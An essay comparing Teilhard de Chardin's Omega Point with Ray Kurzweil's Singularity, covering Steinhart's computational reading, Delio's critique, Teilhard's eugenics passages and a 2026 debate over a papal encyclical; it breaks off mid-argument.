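# Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point and Ray Kurzweil's Singularity: parallels, differences and the question of influence

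## Teilhard's convergence and Kurzweil's six epochs

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, used the term Omega Point for the final state of evolution, in which human minds come together around a single divine centre. He set the idea out most fully in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects the resulting intelligence to spread from Earth through the whole universe. Philosophers, theologians and essayists have remarked on the similarity, and some suspect that Kurzweil and other writers on the Singularity adopted Teilhard's ideas, knowingly or not.

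### Teilhard and his book

Teilhard came from the Auvergne, in central France, and entered the Jesuit order in 1899. According to *The Human Phenomenon*, a note in *Theological Studies* on the book's American edition, his passion for palaeontology dates from three years of teaching in Cairo. He served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, took a doctorate at the University of Paris in 1922 and made his first long research trip to China in 1923. He kept returning until 1946 and worked closely with the excavators at Choukoutien, the site of the Peking Man fossils. He published several hundred papers and monographs on palaeontology and anthropology.

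*The Phenomenon of Man*, the work that later made Teilhard famous, grew out of a shorter essay of 1930. He dated the main text "Peking, June 1938–June 1940". His superiors in the Jesuit order would not let him publish on evolution, faith and humanity. He sent manuscripts to friends in Europe, who duplicated them, and some copies reached his superiors, who already distrusted new currents in French theology. He willed his papers to a group of friends. He died of a heart attack on Easter Sunday 1955, and the French edition came out later that year without going through the procedures of the order or the Church. An English translation followed in 1959, with an introduction by the biologist Julian Huxley.

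*The Human Phenomenon* points out that the ban kept reviewers and critics from testing the argument while Teilhard could still revise it. As a result, some of the book's central terms lack a firm definition.

### From matter to the noosphere

Teilhard presents the book as science, describing observable phenomena and leaving metaphysics and theology to others. He starts with matter, holding that everything has a "without", which physicists can measure, and a "within", which in a molecule is the faintest beginning of consciousness. As atoms combine into molecules, molecules into cells and cells into animals, the within grows stronger at each step. Under his law of complexity-consciousness, more complex organisation always goes with more developed consciousness. He regards this link as beyond dispute for living things on Earth, and claims as his original contribution the idea that it holds everywhere,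 as a trend of the whole cosmos.

Teilhard argues that even a molecule has a psyche, though nobody can detect it. He defends this with an example from physics. A moving body gains mass, and physicists assume and can calculate this gain even at low speeds, where it is far too small to observe. Teilhard thinks he can assume a molecule's psyche in the same way. The analogy is weaker than he supposes, because physicists have an equation for the gain in mass and can check it at high speeds, whereas he has no scale on which to measure consciousness at any level. Huxley, though an admirer, was also uneasy about this part of the argument and would have preferred to call complexity a precondition of mind rather than its cause.

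Teilhard also has to explain why complexity should rise in a universe whose usable energy is running down. He divides energy into two kinds. Tangential energy is ordinary energy, which physicists measure and which dissipates. Radial energy is psychic and does not dissipate, and it draws things towards greater complexity and a stronger "within", or inner life.

For Teilhard, the decisive threshold comes with human beings, who can reflect on their own consciousness. *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay on the website Religion Online, repeats his point that an animal knows, but only man "knows that he knows". From then on, new arrangements come more from deliberate invention than from chance, and people feel real sympathy and antipathy for one another. They also foresee their own deaths and demand to survive them, and much of the later argument depends on that demand.

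Reflective beings have spread over the planet and formed what Teilhard calls the noosphere, a layer of thought on top of the layer of living things. He coined the word in 1925. Huxley complained that Teilhard had not made clear whether it meant thinking people and all their relations or the body of ideas in which they live.

Successful groups of animals, left to themselves, branch into many species. Huxley counts about 8,500 species of bird and over half a million of insect. Humanity has remained one species because its branches keep meeting, interbreeding and exchanging ideas before they can separate. Teilhard compares this pattern to the meridians on a globe, which spread apart from one pole and close in again towards the other. The Earth's shape is also part of his explanation. People could drift apart for ever in unlimited space, but a growing population on a sphere of fixed size has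 to pack more tightly, while railways, aeroplanes and radio bring everyone within reach of everyone else. Under this pressure, minds stimulate one another. He calls the process convergence and expects it to turn the noosphere into something that functions as a single vast grain of thought.

### Why convergence needs Omega

Teilhard was writing as the Second World War began, and he recognised that attempts to organise people en masse had so far ended in Communism and National Socialism, an obvious objection to his idea of convergence. He called this result "the crystal instead of the cell". He argued that these attempts joined people through their material interests and neglected the person. Pressure can pack people together without uniting them, and in his view only love joins them by what is deepest in each. Since nobody can love an anonymous collective, he concluded that convergence needs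 a personal centre that people can love.

Teilhard also argues from the nature of consciousness that Omega must be a personal centre. If evolution is a rise of consciousness, it should culminate in a supreme consciousness. Human consciousness is at its highest when it reflects on itself and can say "I", so the supreme consciousness must do this to a still higher degree. An impersonal energy or a diffuse world-soul would be a step backwards.

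Omega must also keep the persons it gathers. Teilhard thinks it would be a colossal waste if Omega kept only what people leave behind, such as their ideas, discoveries and works of art, because these are "only the shadow of ourselves". Each human being is a centre of awareness that reflects the universe in its own way, and nobody can pass that on to someone else. If Omega is to collect consciousness, each consciousness has to arrive still aware of itself.

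He supports this with a general rule, "union differentiates". Cells specialise when they belong to a body, and lovers possess themselves most fully when they say they are lost in each other. The cell is an awkward example, since a cell usually loses its ability to live alone when it specialises. But the rule explains why he rejects the kind of pantheism in which souls dissolve like salt in water. He pictures Omega as a distinct centre in a system of centres, which become more distinct from one another as they approach it. On this view, the egoist is right to want to become fully himself but wrong to pull away from other people to do it.

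Teilhard argues that Omega must already exist, rather than come into being at the end of the process. Love, he argues, weakens with distance and still more with separation in time, so a being that will exist only in the remote future could not draw people together today. In his words, "To be supremely attractive, Omega must be supremely present." He also argues that whatever rests on the Earth will vanish with it, and he thinks a humanity that foresaw the total loss of its work would "go on strike". Omega must therefore be independent of the physical forces that will one day collapse.

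From these requirements he derives four attributes:

- autonomy, because Omega does not depend on the minds that converge on it
- actuality, because it exists now
- irreversibility, because nothing can undo it
- transcendence, because it stands outside the space and time that it gathers in.

These arguments infer that Omega exists from what convergence would require. A sceptic can agree that humanity will never unite without Omega and conclude that humanity will never unite. Teilhard partly concedes the point, writing that his whole construction is vain ideology unless people can already perceive some trace of Omega's action. He finds that trace in Christianity, especially in the love it inspires, and admits that he would probably never have framed the hypothesis had he not already found its model in his faith. He identifies Omega with Christ. *The Cosmo-Mystic*, an account of his thought,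 quotes a 1946 essay in which he claims that the cosmic attributes of Christ in John and Paul take on their full dimension only within a convergent evolution.

For Teilhard, the process ends at a critical point, when the noosphere has become as complex and as centred as it can. Humanity as a whole then reflects upon itself, as individuals once began to do, and the collective mind leaves the planet and its material condition behind to rest on Omega. He considers whether life might instead spread to other planets or make psychic contact with other noospheres, but judges both too improbable to dwell on.

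Teilhard describes two ways the world might end. Science may have conquered disease and hunger by then, and hatred may have disappeared. Or evil may grow alongside good until the noosphere splits, and only the part that accepts Omega reaches it. He gives no date, saying only that an immense period remains. In the postscript he denies that success is certain, because both chance and human freedom affect the outcome, though he thinks large numbers of people improve the odds.

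### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil came to his subject from engineering. As an inventor in the 1970s, he concluded that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications were improving so that he could design for machines that did not exist yet. By the 1990s he had developed these models into a general theory of evolution. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, sent him to a Unitarian church that studied one religion after another. He says his real religion growing up was a veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas.

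Kurzweil defines evolution as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order". He considers patterns of information the fundamental reality, pointing out that the particles in a human body change within weeks while the pattern continues. He therefore divides the history of the universe into epochs according to what holds the information.

| Epoch | What stores the information | What develops from it |
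|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Technology that masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | A technological base that has absorbed the methods of biology | A vastly larger, mostly nonbiological intelligence that spreads through the universe |
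| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | |

Kurzweil uses the term "indirection" for the way one epoch leads to the next, in which evolution creates a capability and then uses it to build the next stage. Carbon can form bonds in four directions and so build complex molecules, and in time DNA came to keep a record of evolution's experiments. DNA could guide the growth of animals with sense organs and nervous systems. Early brains recognised patterns. Human brains added abstract models of the world that let people predict the effects of a change, and the opposable thumb let them act on those predictions. People made simple mechanisms, then automatic machines, and eventually computers that can sense, store and evaluate information.

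Kurzweil also argues that evolution speeds up as it proceeds, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. He treats technology as the continuation of biological evolution, so the law covers both. In his account, evolution accelerates because the products of one stage become tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more investment, which speeds up its development further. In 2005 he estimated that the rate of fundamental technical innovation was doubling every decade. He expects growth to become so steep that people without enhanced minds would experience it as a rupture in history. It would still be finite, although the word "singularity" might suggest infinite growth to a mathematician.

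The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In 2005, Kurzweil expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's. Machines would then combine human skill at recognising patterns with their own speed, exact memory and ability to share knowledge. They could also read and rewrite their own designs, so each generation would produce a better one more quickly.

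Kurzweil imagines people taking part physically, with billions of nanobots (microscopic robots) in the brain's capillaries interacting with their neurons. The biological part of the mind would keep a fixed capacity, while the artificial part would at least double in power every year and soon do most of the thinking.

Kurzweil does not regard this as the end of humanity. He defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limits, so "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". Someone who ties humanity to the body would say instead that machines had replaced humans. Kurzweil adds that two machines, or a million, could merge their minds into one and then separate again. He compares this to falling in love, which human biology manages only fleetingly and unreliably. The same powers would amplify human destructiveness, and he calls the period neither utopian nor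 dystopian. He uses the term "singularitarian" for someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence saturates the matter and energy around it, reorganising them to compute as well as physics allows. As it approaches the limit of what its neighbourhood can provide, it spreads outward, soon at the highest speed at which information can travel. How long it takes to fill the universe depends on whether anything can get round the speed of light. Kurzweil thinks there are hints that something might, but admits that the idea is highly speculative. He still says that the universe's "ultimate destiny" is to be full of intelligence. His charts of accelerating change cover billions of years of biological and technological evolution, but nearly all the events on them happened on Earth, so they don't directly support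 a claim about the whole universe.

### The 2024 sequel

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps all six epochs and both of his dates. He still expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, a forecast he first made in 1999, and the Singularity to arrive in about 2045. He places humanity in the fourth epoch and expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes the test. This doesn't quite fit his 2005 claim that the Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, which would put its start around 2029 rather than 2045.

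Kurzweil's account of the merger between human and machine intelligence has become more specific. He expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By 2045, he expects them to have extended their minds many millions of times over. He describes a sixth epoch in which intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised to compute at the greatest possible density.

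In the sequel, Kurzweil also keeps the law of accelerating returns but focuses it on information technologies. He argues that these become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his figures, a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing the sequel as it had in 2005. He now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, longer than the estimate of about a year he gave in 2005, but he still expects the Singularity in 2045.

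## How closely the stages and the final states match

Teilhard and Kurzweil both describe a universe that produces matter, life and thought in turn, at an increasing pace, and ends in something close to God. Two writers have matched the accounts stage by stage. They identify a real similarity in what Teilhard and Kurzweil expected of machines, but they also make the two accounts match more neatly than they do in the originals.

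### The stages

The philosopher Eric Steinhart wrote *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (2008) for transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. He wanted to show them that Teilhard had anticipated many of their ideas. Because he considered Teilhard's vocabulary obsolete, he reformulated the theory in the terms of computer science.

Steinhart starts with complexity, which Teilhard measured by the number of a thing's elements and the links between them. Steinhart prefers "logical depth", which is roughly the time a computer would need to generate the object from a program close to the shortest possible. A crystal has little depth because a short program can generate it quickly by repeating one pattern, while a living cell has a great deal because its structure is the product of a long history.

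He then replaces consciousness with computation, so Teilhard's law of complexity-consciousness becomes a law that computing power increases with complexity. One computer is more powerful than another if it can simulate the other but the other can't simulate it. In principle, this definition provides the scale that Teilhard lacked. But it works poorly for advanced machines, because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory, so the definition ranks such computers by little except memory.

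The substitution also narrows the law, which Teilhard extended to the whole cosmos. Steinhart thinks Teilhard was wrong to credit polymers, cells or sponges with consciousness, and he doubts that atoms even compute. In Steinhart's version, computation begins with networks of molecules that regulate one another's production, so the law covers life and its products but not most of the universe.

Steinhart tells Teilhard's cosmic history in six epochs and says that Teilhard's own epochs closely resemble Kurzweil's. But he also says that he divided Teilhard's material into Kurzweil's six epochs himself, to show how Kurzweil takes up the vision, so the matching number is no evidence of a likeness. When Steinhart later lists the past stages that Teilhard observed, he counts four (stars, planets, living things and intelligence), which are not Kurzweil's first four. A passage that Steinhart quotes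 from Teilhard's *The Future of Man* has only three phases, in which molecules group into cells, cells into organisms up to human beings, and people into a single planetary organism.

In his 2017 *Cabinet* magazine essay *Theologies of Information*, the artist and writer Chris Wiley attributes six epochs to Teilhard himself. He says they mirror Kurzweil's "nearly perfectly" and argues that the overlap undermines Kurzweil's attempt to present his forecasts as fact rather than faith.

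| Kurzweil's epoch | Steinhart's version of Teilhard | Wiley's version of Teilhard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms form, many of them in stars | Geogenesis, the development of the Earth |
| 2. Biology | Molecules and cells organise themselves on planets | Biogenesis, the development of life |
| 3. Brains | Nervous systems and self-consciousness | Psychogenesis, the development of brains |
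| 4. Technology | Tools and machines as organs outside the body | Anthropogenesis, the development of humankind |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Humanity and its machines form a planetary mind | Noogenesis, the development of the noosphere |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Intelligence passes a critical point and leaves matter behind | Cosmogenesis, the development of cosmic consciousness |

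Wiley's second and third stages fit well, although almost any history of evolution would put life before brains. The first fits less well, because Kurzweil's history begins with the Big Bang, billions of years before the Earth formed. The fifth doesn't fit at all, because Wiley himself says noogenesis begins with human consciousness, whereas Kurzweil's fifth epoch is still in the future. Steinhart has the same problem, because he dates the birth of the noosphere from the fusion of humanity with technology, but Teilhard thought people had been forming it since they began to reflect.

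Wiley's use of "cosmogenesis" is also doubtful. He makes it the last of six stages, but Teilhard normally uses the word for the development of the whole universe. Huxley says in his introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man* that Teilhard wanted people to speak of cosmogenesis instead of cosmology, because he saw the universe as a process. In that sense cosmogenesis began with the first matter and includes all the other stages. Wiley adds that Teilhard also calls the final stage Christogenesis. That name suits it better, since Teilhard identifies Omega with Christ, but nothing in Kurzweil's sixth epoch corresponds to Christogenesis.

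Teilhard's writing about machines is better evidence for a parallel. Steinhart quotes him comparing technology to a great body being born, with limbs, a nervous system and a memory. Teilhard praised electronic computers for relieving the brain of tedious work and speeding up thought, and he expected machines to form a single network around the Earth. He also thought that the discovery of genes would soon give people control over heredity, and that thought might one day perfect "the thinking instrument itself". Kurzweil develops the same expectations in far more technical detail in his account of the fourth and fifth epochs.

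### Acceleration

Steinhart also credits Teilhard with noticing that technology speeds up, and reads him as arguing that information technology grows in "geometrical progression", multiplying by a fixed ratio at each step. Steinhart sees this as a primitive version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But in the passages Steinhart quotes, Teilhard gives no ratio or time interval. Teilhard also uses the phrase for the rise in complexity from single-celled animals to the higher many-celled ones, where he is comparing kinds of animal, not dates. He seems to mean little more than a very steep increase.

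Teilhard and Kurzweil are closer on the cause of the acceleration. Teilhard wrote that machines help to make other machines, and so multiply their own growth. This idea is also the core of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

Kurzweil, unlike Teilhard, quantifies the rate of progress. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see roughly 200 centuries of progress at the 2001 rate. *The Singularity Is Near* repeated the figure as 20,000 years.

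He seems to have reached it as follows. Let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. The rate is then 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020 and, after ten doublings, 1,024 by 2100. If each decade counts in full at the rate it closes with, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This method credits the whole of a decade with a speed that progress reaches only at the end of it. If the rate climbs continuously, the total is

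(10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's other figures also fit the closing rates. He says that a century's worth of progress will take 25 years, and the closing rates give exactly that (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). With continuous growth it would take about 30 years. Long Now's *Escape velocity*, a summary of one of his talks, gives 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. The closing rates yield 10,220 for the first 90 years.

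The shortcut inflates the total by more than a third but doesn't change the order of magnitude. The simple sum also leaves out Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration is itself increasing, which would raise the total again. The total depends much more on the assumption of a doubling every decade.

The Princeton CITP blog post *How Much Progress?* objects that such a doubling means growth of about 7% a year. Projected backwards, this implies that people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in all of human history before 1992. The objection is strong against a constant doubling time, but Kurzweil can reply that doublings used to take longer. His own figures require this, because a constant ten-year doubling would make all progress before 2000 worth only about 14 years at the rate of 2000, and he credits the twentieth century alone with 20. Neither his estimate nor the objection is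 based on an agreed unit of progress, so the 20,000 years can't be checked directly.

### Two meanings of singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. As *x* approaches zero, for example, 1/*x* grows beyond any limit. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) uses this meaning to explain the name of Kurzweil's Singularity, with the rate of progress as the function that grows towards infinity. Kurzweil denies that the rate ever becomes infinite. In *The Singularity*, a talk on the website Edge, he describes the word as a term from physics that he and others apply to history by analogy.

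The appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book gives the mathematical reason, using *W* for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, it grows exponentially, and if the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, *W* grows faster still. In both cases it remains finite at every date. If the rate were proportional to *W*², however, *W* would reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil rejects this last kind of growth because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a universe with finite matter and energy.

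Exponential growth is easily confused with growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date. Kurzweil says that the first 20 years' worth of progress after 2000 will take 14 years and the next 20 only seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the halving and calls the result absurd. The series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28, so infinitely many steps would fit in before 2028. But Kurzweil gives only the first two steps. If the rate doubles every decade, successive steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep getting shorter, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit in before any date.

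According to *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, earlier writers used "singularity" for an event, the arrival of machine superintelligence, after which nobody could predict the future. The review calls Kurzweil's definition vaguer, since he describes a period of very fast change.

Teilhard's critical point is a true threshold. He calls humanity's passage across it a "dematerialization" and ties it to the parousia, the return of Christ. In a sentence Steinhart quotes, he writes that the spark of the parousia can pass only between Heaven and a humanity that has reached collective maturity. Crossing the threshold therefore depends on humanity's maturity and Heaven's action, and speed alone is not enough.

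Steinhart calls both Teilhard's and Kurzweil's events a singularity, which makes them look more alike than they are. In his abstract, he says Teilhard was almost surely the first to discuss accelerating technology leading to a Singularity. Later in the paper, he explains that Teilhard expected a period of rapid change in which humanity would fuse with technology, followed by "the Singularity," by which Steinhart means Teilhard's critical point. Kurzweil uses the word for the fusion itself.

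### God and the waking universe

In Kurzweil's account, the universe wakes up because people and their machines fill it with intelligence. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), an interview for What Is Enlightenment?, the interviewer said that some scientists think the universe is already intelligent. Kurzweil answered that the universe as a whole isn't intelligent yet but will become so as human intelligence spreads through it. He expects this intelligence to decide the fate of the cosmos, including whether to let gravity and other forces pull it apart.

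Kurzweil discusses God in similar terms. His 2005 book includes a dialogue in which Bill Gates asks whether the new religion they are imagining has a God. Kurzweil replies, "Not yet, but there will be." He says that a universe saturated with conscious intelligence is about as close to God as he can imagine. *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Lincoln Cannon, 2014) quotes a similar answer from the film *Transcendent Man*, in which Kurzweil says "not yet" when asked whether God exists.

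Elsewhere in the book Kurzweil is more careful, and says that evolution moves towards God without arriving. Monotheists, he notes, describe God as having infinite knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, and evolution increases all of these but never makes them infinite. The God he expects is therefore an immense but finite mind. He estimates that the universe can support only about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. If a future civilisation could create and colonise other universes, its intelligence might exceed any given limit, but he calls this speculative.

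Kurzweil also expects this mind to be conscious, but he argues that no objective test can settle whether anything is conscious, because science can measure only behaviour and what goes on in a brain or machine. He predicts that people will come to accept intelligent machines as conscious, but he calls this a political and psychological prediction. By his own argument, nobody could establish that the universe had become conscious, however much it computed.

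Teilhard and Kurzweil come closer on the union of minds. Gates objects that computers can merge but human beings each have an individuality that nobody can bridge. Kurzweil replies that machine intelligences will be able to merge and remain individuals at the same time. Teilhard also expects both, since he holds that union differentiates. Kurzweil, however, treats the combination as an option that better hardware provides, while Teilhard thinks it follows from love and that people become more fully themselves because they unite.

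They differ more sharply on where intelligence is heading. In Kurzweil's account, it spreads outwards through space. Teilhard wondered whether people might reach Venus or beyond, but regarded such expansion as a dead end. Steinhart's explanation is that matter can support only so much computation, so an expanding intelligence would eventually reach a limit. He cites Kurzweil for that limit, and the argument sounds much more like Kurzweil than Teilhard, who thought travel to other planets too improbable to count on. Teilhard expected humanity to leave the Earth spiritually and join an Omega that already exists.

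### Steinhart's pleroma of computers

Steinhart tries to bring the two endings together through the pleroma (Greek for "fullness"), Teilhard's word for the medium in which persons reach perfection and harmony. According to Steinhart, Teilhard denies that the pleroma is material but insists that it is physical and extends to the galaxies. To explain how something could be physical without being material, Steinhart turns to theories that treat the universe as a computation. In these theories, every point of space is a small computer, and a particle of matter is a stable pattern that moves across the network, much as a shape moves across a screen while the pixels stay in place.

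Steinhart suggests that this network is the pleroma, and that each of its computers is infinitely powerful. His model is the accelerating Turing machine, an imaginary computer that performs each step in half the time of the previous one, so it completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. He views a person as a program that now runs on flesh. At the critical point, human programs would move to the network and no longer need matter. This offers a way to understand Teilhard's talk of leaving the Earth spiritually. Steinhart thinks it also makes sense of Kurzweil's conjecture that intelligence will prove stronger than the great physical forces.

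He explains the resurrection of the dead in the same way. He argues that some civilisation will probably reach the pleroma and could then simulate every less advanced civilisation. Ethics and the desire for complete knowledge would oblige it to do so, so it would run the programs of everyone who has ever lived. The physicist Frank Tipler had already proposed a resurrection by computer, but on machines made of matter.

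Steinhart takes Omega to be the final state of this network, in which every person's program contains a perfect simulation of every other. He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the American philosopher Josiah Royce. A perfect map of England, drawn on the ground in England, would have to include a map of itself, which would include another, and so on forever. Several such maps could each contain all the others and still show England from different positions. Similarly, each person could contain everyone else and remain distinct, which is how Steinhart interprets Teilhard's hope that God will be "all in everyone".

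Steinhart offers all this as an interpretation and concedes that nobody can be certain humanity will reach even the fifth epoch. The theologian Ilia Delio has since disputed his reading. The computers, the infinite processing power and the civilisation that reruns the dead are Steinhart's additions to Teilhard. They don't bring Teilhard much closer to Kurzweil, because a machine that finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time has the kind of infinity that Kurzweil excludes from his Singularity.

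One of Kurzweil's own thought experiments counts against the idea that running a dead person's program again would resurrect that person. He imagines someone copying the pattern of his brain and body and then destroying the original, and he concludes that the copy would be someone else and that he would be dead. He doesn't think this settles the question of identity, since the body replaces its own matter all the time. The problem matters for Teilhard too, because he required each consciousness to reach Omega still aware of itself, and a new mind with the same memories might not meet that condition.

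Steinhart also changes when Omega exists. He quotes Teilhard's insistence that the universal centre must be "pre-existing and transcendent", but in his own version only the network exists from the start, and Omega is the state it reaches at the end. Teilhard had ruled this out because an Omega that did not yet exist could not attract anyone now.

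## What critics say divides the two, and the weakness they say both share

Steinhart presented Teilhard as a forerunner of transhumanism. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister who teaches theology at Villanova University, thinks Steinhart misunderstood Teilhard's purpose. In her view, Teilhard wanted technology to deepen life and unite people through love, while transhumanists such as Kurzweil want it to free individuals from the limits of biology. Other critics care less about that difference because they think both men make the same weak argument, treating a past trend as a guarantee of how everything will end.

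### Transhuman and ultrahuman

Delio set out the contrast in "Transhumanism or Ultrahumanism?", a 2012 article in *Theology and Science*. Steinhart had written that Teilhard argued for using technology to take humanity beyond the limits of natural biology. Delio replied that Teilhard wanted "to deepen the whole biological process of life", as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*.

She gives her reasons more fully in *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished Universe* (2020). Teilhard distinguished "well being", which material progress can supply, from "more being", which comes with growth in consciousness. Computers interested him because they connect people, and people gain more being through connection. Delio concludes that the noosphere is about the deepening of love and has nothing to do with superintelligence. She also thinks Teilhard would have rejected the hope of abolishing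 suffering and death, since he believed that love grows through both, as in the death and resurrection of Christ. She cites Kurzweil as expecting digital immortality to make bodily presence irrelevant.

Nicastro also objects that extracting the mind from the body and running it elsewhere would go against the course of evolution, because mind and matter have grown complex together. The objection appears in *Transhumanism or Ultrahumanism?*, a short piece for the Center for Christogenesis, which Delio founded.

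This is a fair account of what Kurzweil wants for individuals. In a passage that Steinhart quotes, he looks forward to overcoming the limits of "our biological bodies and brains" and to living as long as one likes. But he also expects minds to merge, and his sixth epoch is hardly about individuals. Nicastro's objection also applies to Teilhard, because in his account humanity leaves its material condition behind at the critical point.

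The labels are also less Teilhard's own than Delio implies by calling the contrast between transhumanism and ultrahumanism his "key distinction". Lambert (2020), in *Teilhard de Chardin et le « transhumain »*, traced the vocabulary through Teilhard's writings and found the adjective "transhuman" in 1937 and the verb "transhumanise" in 1949, for humanity going to the very end of itself, but never "transhumanism". In one sentence that Steinhart quotes, the critical point is the Ultra-Human's "accession to some sort of Trans-Human", so the trans-human there is the higher state and the ultra-human is on the way to it. Lambert still agrees with Delio on the main point and thinks it illegitimate to link Teilhard too quickly with today's transhumanist movement.

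### Eugenics and the super-brain

Several passages in Teilhard are hard to reconcile with Delio's view that he did not want technology to alter biological limits. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he complained that people had let their race develop at random. He called for "a nobly human form of eugenics" to replace natural selection in the coming centuries, and added that eugenics for individuals leads to eugenics for society. He also thought that people might one day produce a new wave of organisms, an artificial "neo-life" that the Earth could no longer produce unaided.

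Teilhard's remarks on computers raise a similar problem. He described radio, television and electronic computers as together manifesting "a kind of super-Brain", capable of mastering some higher sphere of the universe, and he called the noosphere "a stupendous thinking machine". He may have thought the machine's purpose was love, but he was plainly interested in its power too.

Lambert, who teaches at the University of Namur in Belgium, found harsher passages in "Human Energy", an essay Teilhard finished in Peking in October 1937. In it, Teilhard says biology and medicine should master disease and sterility, and also bring out "a higher human type" by means that include selection, hormones and hygiene. He wants people to try everything, though with the precautions of an organised research programme. He asks how far the development of the strong should take precedence over the preservation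 of the weak. He also wonders whether hospitals spend too much effort on saving what is often only a remnant of life, and whether a higher passion, for the future success of evolution, ought to balance that care.

Lambert regards this as a contradiction within Teilhard's thought, because measuring progress by the strong conflicts with Teilhard's belief that love respects persons and unites them in their differences. Teilhard also wrote with feeling about the meaning of sick people's lives. Lambert blames excessive technological optimism and doesn't accuse him of contempt for the suffering. Teilhard was not unusual for his time. Eight Jesuit censors examined successive manuscripts of *The Phenomenon of Man* and raised difficulties about evil, the creation of man and descent from more than one couple, but none remarked on the eugenics. However, Pius XI and Pius XII both condemned eugenic sterilisation.

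Lambert thinks Teilhard's own principles can correct the fault. If charity is the test of any change to human beings, then progress must include attention to the most fragile, which rules out eugenics. If humanity's goal is Christ, then people can't remake themselves to fit their own fantasies. This is a reasonable way to use Teilhard, but the argument is Lambert's, since Teilhard's 1937 essay asked what true charity consists of and left the question open.

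Steinhart is therefore right about the means Teilhard was willing to use, and Delio is right about their purpose. But Delio goes too far when she treats a difference of purpose as a disagreement over whether to alter human biology.

### The reply to Leo XIV

In 2026 Delio used the same contrast to criticize Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which concerns the protection of the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. According to Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, the longer of two versions of her reply, Leo discusses transhumanism and posthumanism by name. He rejects the idea of a human-machine hybrid that would cross into "a new evolutionary stage", and he argues that people flourish through their limits rather than in spite of them. Delio cites no passage in which Leo mentions Teilhard, and she complains that he needed Teilhard's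 thought but did not draw on it.

Leo's position was in line with other recent Vatican documents. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026) focused on the challenges of trans- and posthumanism. *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 Vatican note on artificial intelligence, objected that both movements treat the body more as an obstacle than as part of a person's identity. None of this implies hostility to Teilhard. A reader's comment under Delio's essay quotes a March 2025 message in which Pope Francis called Teilhard's attempt at dialogue with the sciences partial and unfinished, "but daring and inspiring".

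The National Catholic Reporter published the shorter version in June. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, Delio focuses on the verb "remain" in Leo's statement that the duty of people in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human". To her, it implies that human nature is already complete and only needs protection. Teilhard would have said "become". He saw the human person as the growing tip of evolution, and technology as the medium in which the next phase is taking place. Delio agrees with Leo that a convergence without love would end in the domination of the mass, but her remedy is a deeper interior life rather than the governance and protection he proposes.

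The longer version distinguishes Omega from a technological singularity in which "techno sapiens" replaces biological humanity. Yet in arguing with Leo, Delio moves closer to the people she had criticised. She accepts his defence of finitude but denies that it is a boundary, because human beings themselves arose when an earlier form surpassed itself, an argument a transhumanist could also make. In the Center for Christogenesis' *AI, Wisdom, and the Awakening Noosphere*, written shortly before the encyclical debate, she describes machines as extensions of the mind, much as spectacles extend the eye. Steinhart had described technology in almost the same way, as a set of organs outside the body.

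Both versions of the reply are weaker for not mentioning eugenics. A dignity that everyone already has, whatever humanity becomes, is what protects a hospital patient from the question Teilhard asked in 1937. Delio could answer with Lambert's test of charity, but she would then need something in human beings that stays the same as they evolve.

In *The desire to upload*, a doctoral dissertation comparing transhumanism with Christian theology, Villegas (2023) concludes instead that the real conflict is over supernaturalism, meaning how far God intervenes in history and directs it. On that view, Teilhard is a possible partner for transhumanists, since he too thinks about evolution in largely naturalistic terms.

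### From a trend to a destiny

Teilhard and Kurzweil share an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Complexity has risen during the history of the universe, and mind has risen with it.
2. The rise has a direction, since each stage prepares the next.
3. Therefore the rise will reach its end.

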